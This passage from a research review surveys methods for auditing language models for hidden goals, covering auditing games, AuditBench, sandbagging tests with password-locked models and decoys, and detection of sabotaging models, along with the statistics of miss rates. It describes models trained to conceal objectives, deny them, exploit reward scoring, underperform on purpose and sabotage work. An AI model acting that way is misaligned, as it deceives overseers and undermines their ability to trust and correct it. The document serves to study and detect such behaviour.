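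In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), their analysis included eight auditing techniques.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that avoid this problem by starting afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that combined many agents' findings found it in 42 percent. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective. However, the developers had used this game while building the agents, so the scores may be too high.

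### AuditBench

One model with one secret is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some secretly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either sample conversations or invented documents about the model, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. In the March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced confessions from about 9 percent to 1 percent in models trained on conversations, and from 51 percent to 2 percent in models trained on documents.

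An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
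| Supplying the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only text. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. On the hardest group, which combined that training with sample conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

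A tool can also find the right evidence without leading to the right answer. One method that splits activations into recognisable features picked up "competitive programming" in a model that cheats on impossible coding problems. The agent using the method still asked the model general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A measure that outputs a single number in bits would presumably be even harder to turn into a question for the model.

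None of the 13 tool configurations estimates mutual information. The closest uses a related quantity, Kullback–Leibler divergence, to select tokens where the model's predictions change between a middle layer and the last one. Anthropic's account of the earlier game doesn't mention an information estimate either. Testing one in such a game would take some thought, because the auditor would need to choose a variable to pair with the activations without knowing which behaviour to look for.

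### Blind tests, decoys and fixed thresholds

All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool wrongly flags a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included decoys in a test for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during an evaluation. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and trained three harmless decoys to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell the two kinds apart without knowing how each model was trained.

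Under rules set before the game began, the auditors had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50 percent, with readable evidence for each accusation. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model of five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Deception probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd behavior.

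Blinding matters because an analyst who knows the answer can keep trying layers, codebooks and thresholds until some combination works. Taylor and colleagues found several methods that looked promising after the auditing game ended, but they point out that success at that point is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier problem. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all five within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts from the other two saboteurs contained clear sabotage, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts per model hid it. Mutual information is also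 an average, so it could hide a few alarming runs in the same way.

Researchers should also fix the alarm threshold in advance and then test on new kinds of cases. *MechAudit-40* (2026) did this for detectors that use activations to recognise 40 types of attack on language models, with a false alarm limit of 1 percent. When a type of attack was missing from the training data, two detectors modelled on earlier designs caught 32.1 and 28.1 percent of its cases, while the paper's own detector caught 81.1 percent. The test shows how much a detector's design can affect transfer, although it covered attacks rather than hidden goals.

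In an encouraging example for hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial, one falsely and one truthfully. Using a threshold carried over from its training distribution, the probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

### Do planted goals resemble natural ones?

A planted goal usually comes from brief extra training on one theme. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find.

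A planted behaviour may also differ in kind from a strategy that a model develops independently. Smith and colleagues question whether the loan model has a strategy or a reflex, and the same doubt applies to planted behaviours. Shkolnikov compares a model with a supplied strategy to a person who reads out someone else's misleading script, and doesn't count AuditBench as evidence that models develop deceptive strategies independently.

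The difference could also make natural goals easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models did not need to reason about underperforming, because training had instilled the habit directly. A model that worked out such a strategy for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning.

This uncertainty makes a method's successes harder to interpret than its failures. If a method can't find a simple planted goal, overseers have no reason to trust it with a subtler one. But even a method that finds every planted goal may depend on traces that natural goals don't leave. Testing on goals that different teams planted in different ways would reduce this risk, though nobody knows which way is closest to ordinary training.

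### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose a detector misses a fraction $m$ of planted cases. The probability that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. If $m$ is 1 percent and $n$ is 300, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. A detector with a miss rate above 1 percent would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, and researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Smaller tests allow much weaker conclusions:

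| Independent cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for three cases applies to the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues caught, if we treat those cases as independent. One miss in 300 cases would raise the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent.

Cases count as independent only if missing one doesn't make missing another more likely. The 56 AuditBench models all come from the same original model and cover only 14 behaviours. A tool that missed one version of the Russian loyalty would probably miss others, so a perfect score on all 56 would support an upper limit on the miss rate of between 5.2 and 19 percent. Investigating each model 16 times measures how consistent the agent is, but adds no new cases.

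The limit also applies only to the kind of case tested. A test on three hundred models with goals planted through sample conversations would provide no statistical limit for goals that arise in some other way.

### Choosing what to investigate and certifying safety

These limits matter much less if overseers use a measure only to decide where to look. In AuditBench, features related to AI regulation led the agent to ask one model about particular laws. The model's answers revealed its bias, so the features didn't have to serve as proof. The agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool that showed it these features, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

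A mutual information estimate could be useful in the same way, but it would have to help investigators find more problems than they would in the same time without it. That is difficult because false leads also take time. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which drew the agent away from questions that would have worked.

Certifying that a model has no hidden goal requires a reliable negative result. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and a detector never raises a false alarm. If it misses 1 percent of hidden goals, a model that passes has about a 0.1 percent chance of having one. But if that 1 percent was measured on planted goals and the detector misses half of natural ones, the chance is 5.3 percent. The test results would look the same in both cases. No published mutual information estimate has a measured miss rate, even for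 planted goals, so a low value can't certify that a model has no hidden goal.

The evidence required depends on which claim someone wants to make:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Two internal variables are dependent | An estimate well above the shuffled values that holds up across sample sizes, codebooks and retrained encoders | The estimate is no higher than the shuffled values, or depends on one codebook |
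| Activations carry information about output the model has yet to produce | The same checks with the later text as the target, and a comparison with the prompt alone and an untrained network | The later text is no more predictable than chance, or the baselines do equally well, so the network deserves no credit |
| The model uses that information | Changing only that information alters the later text as predicted, and random changes of the same size do not | The text stays the same, or any disturbance has a similar effect |
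| The model pursues a goal that it conceals | Behaviour that serves the same goal in different situations, causal evidence that an internal state drives it, and denial or omission when asked. A detector also needs blind tests with decoys, fixed thresholds and goals planted in unfamiliar ways | A reflex or an instruction explains the behaviour, or the detector flags harmless quirks and misses new kinds of goal |
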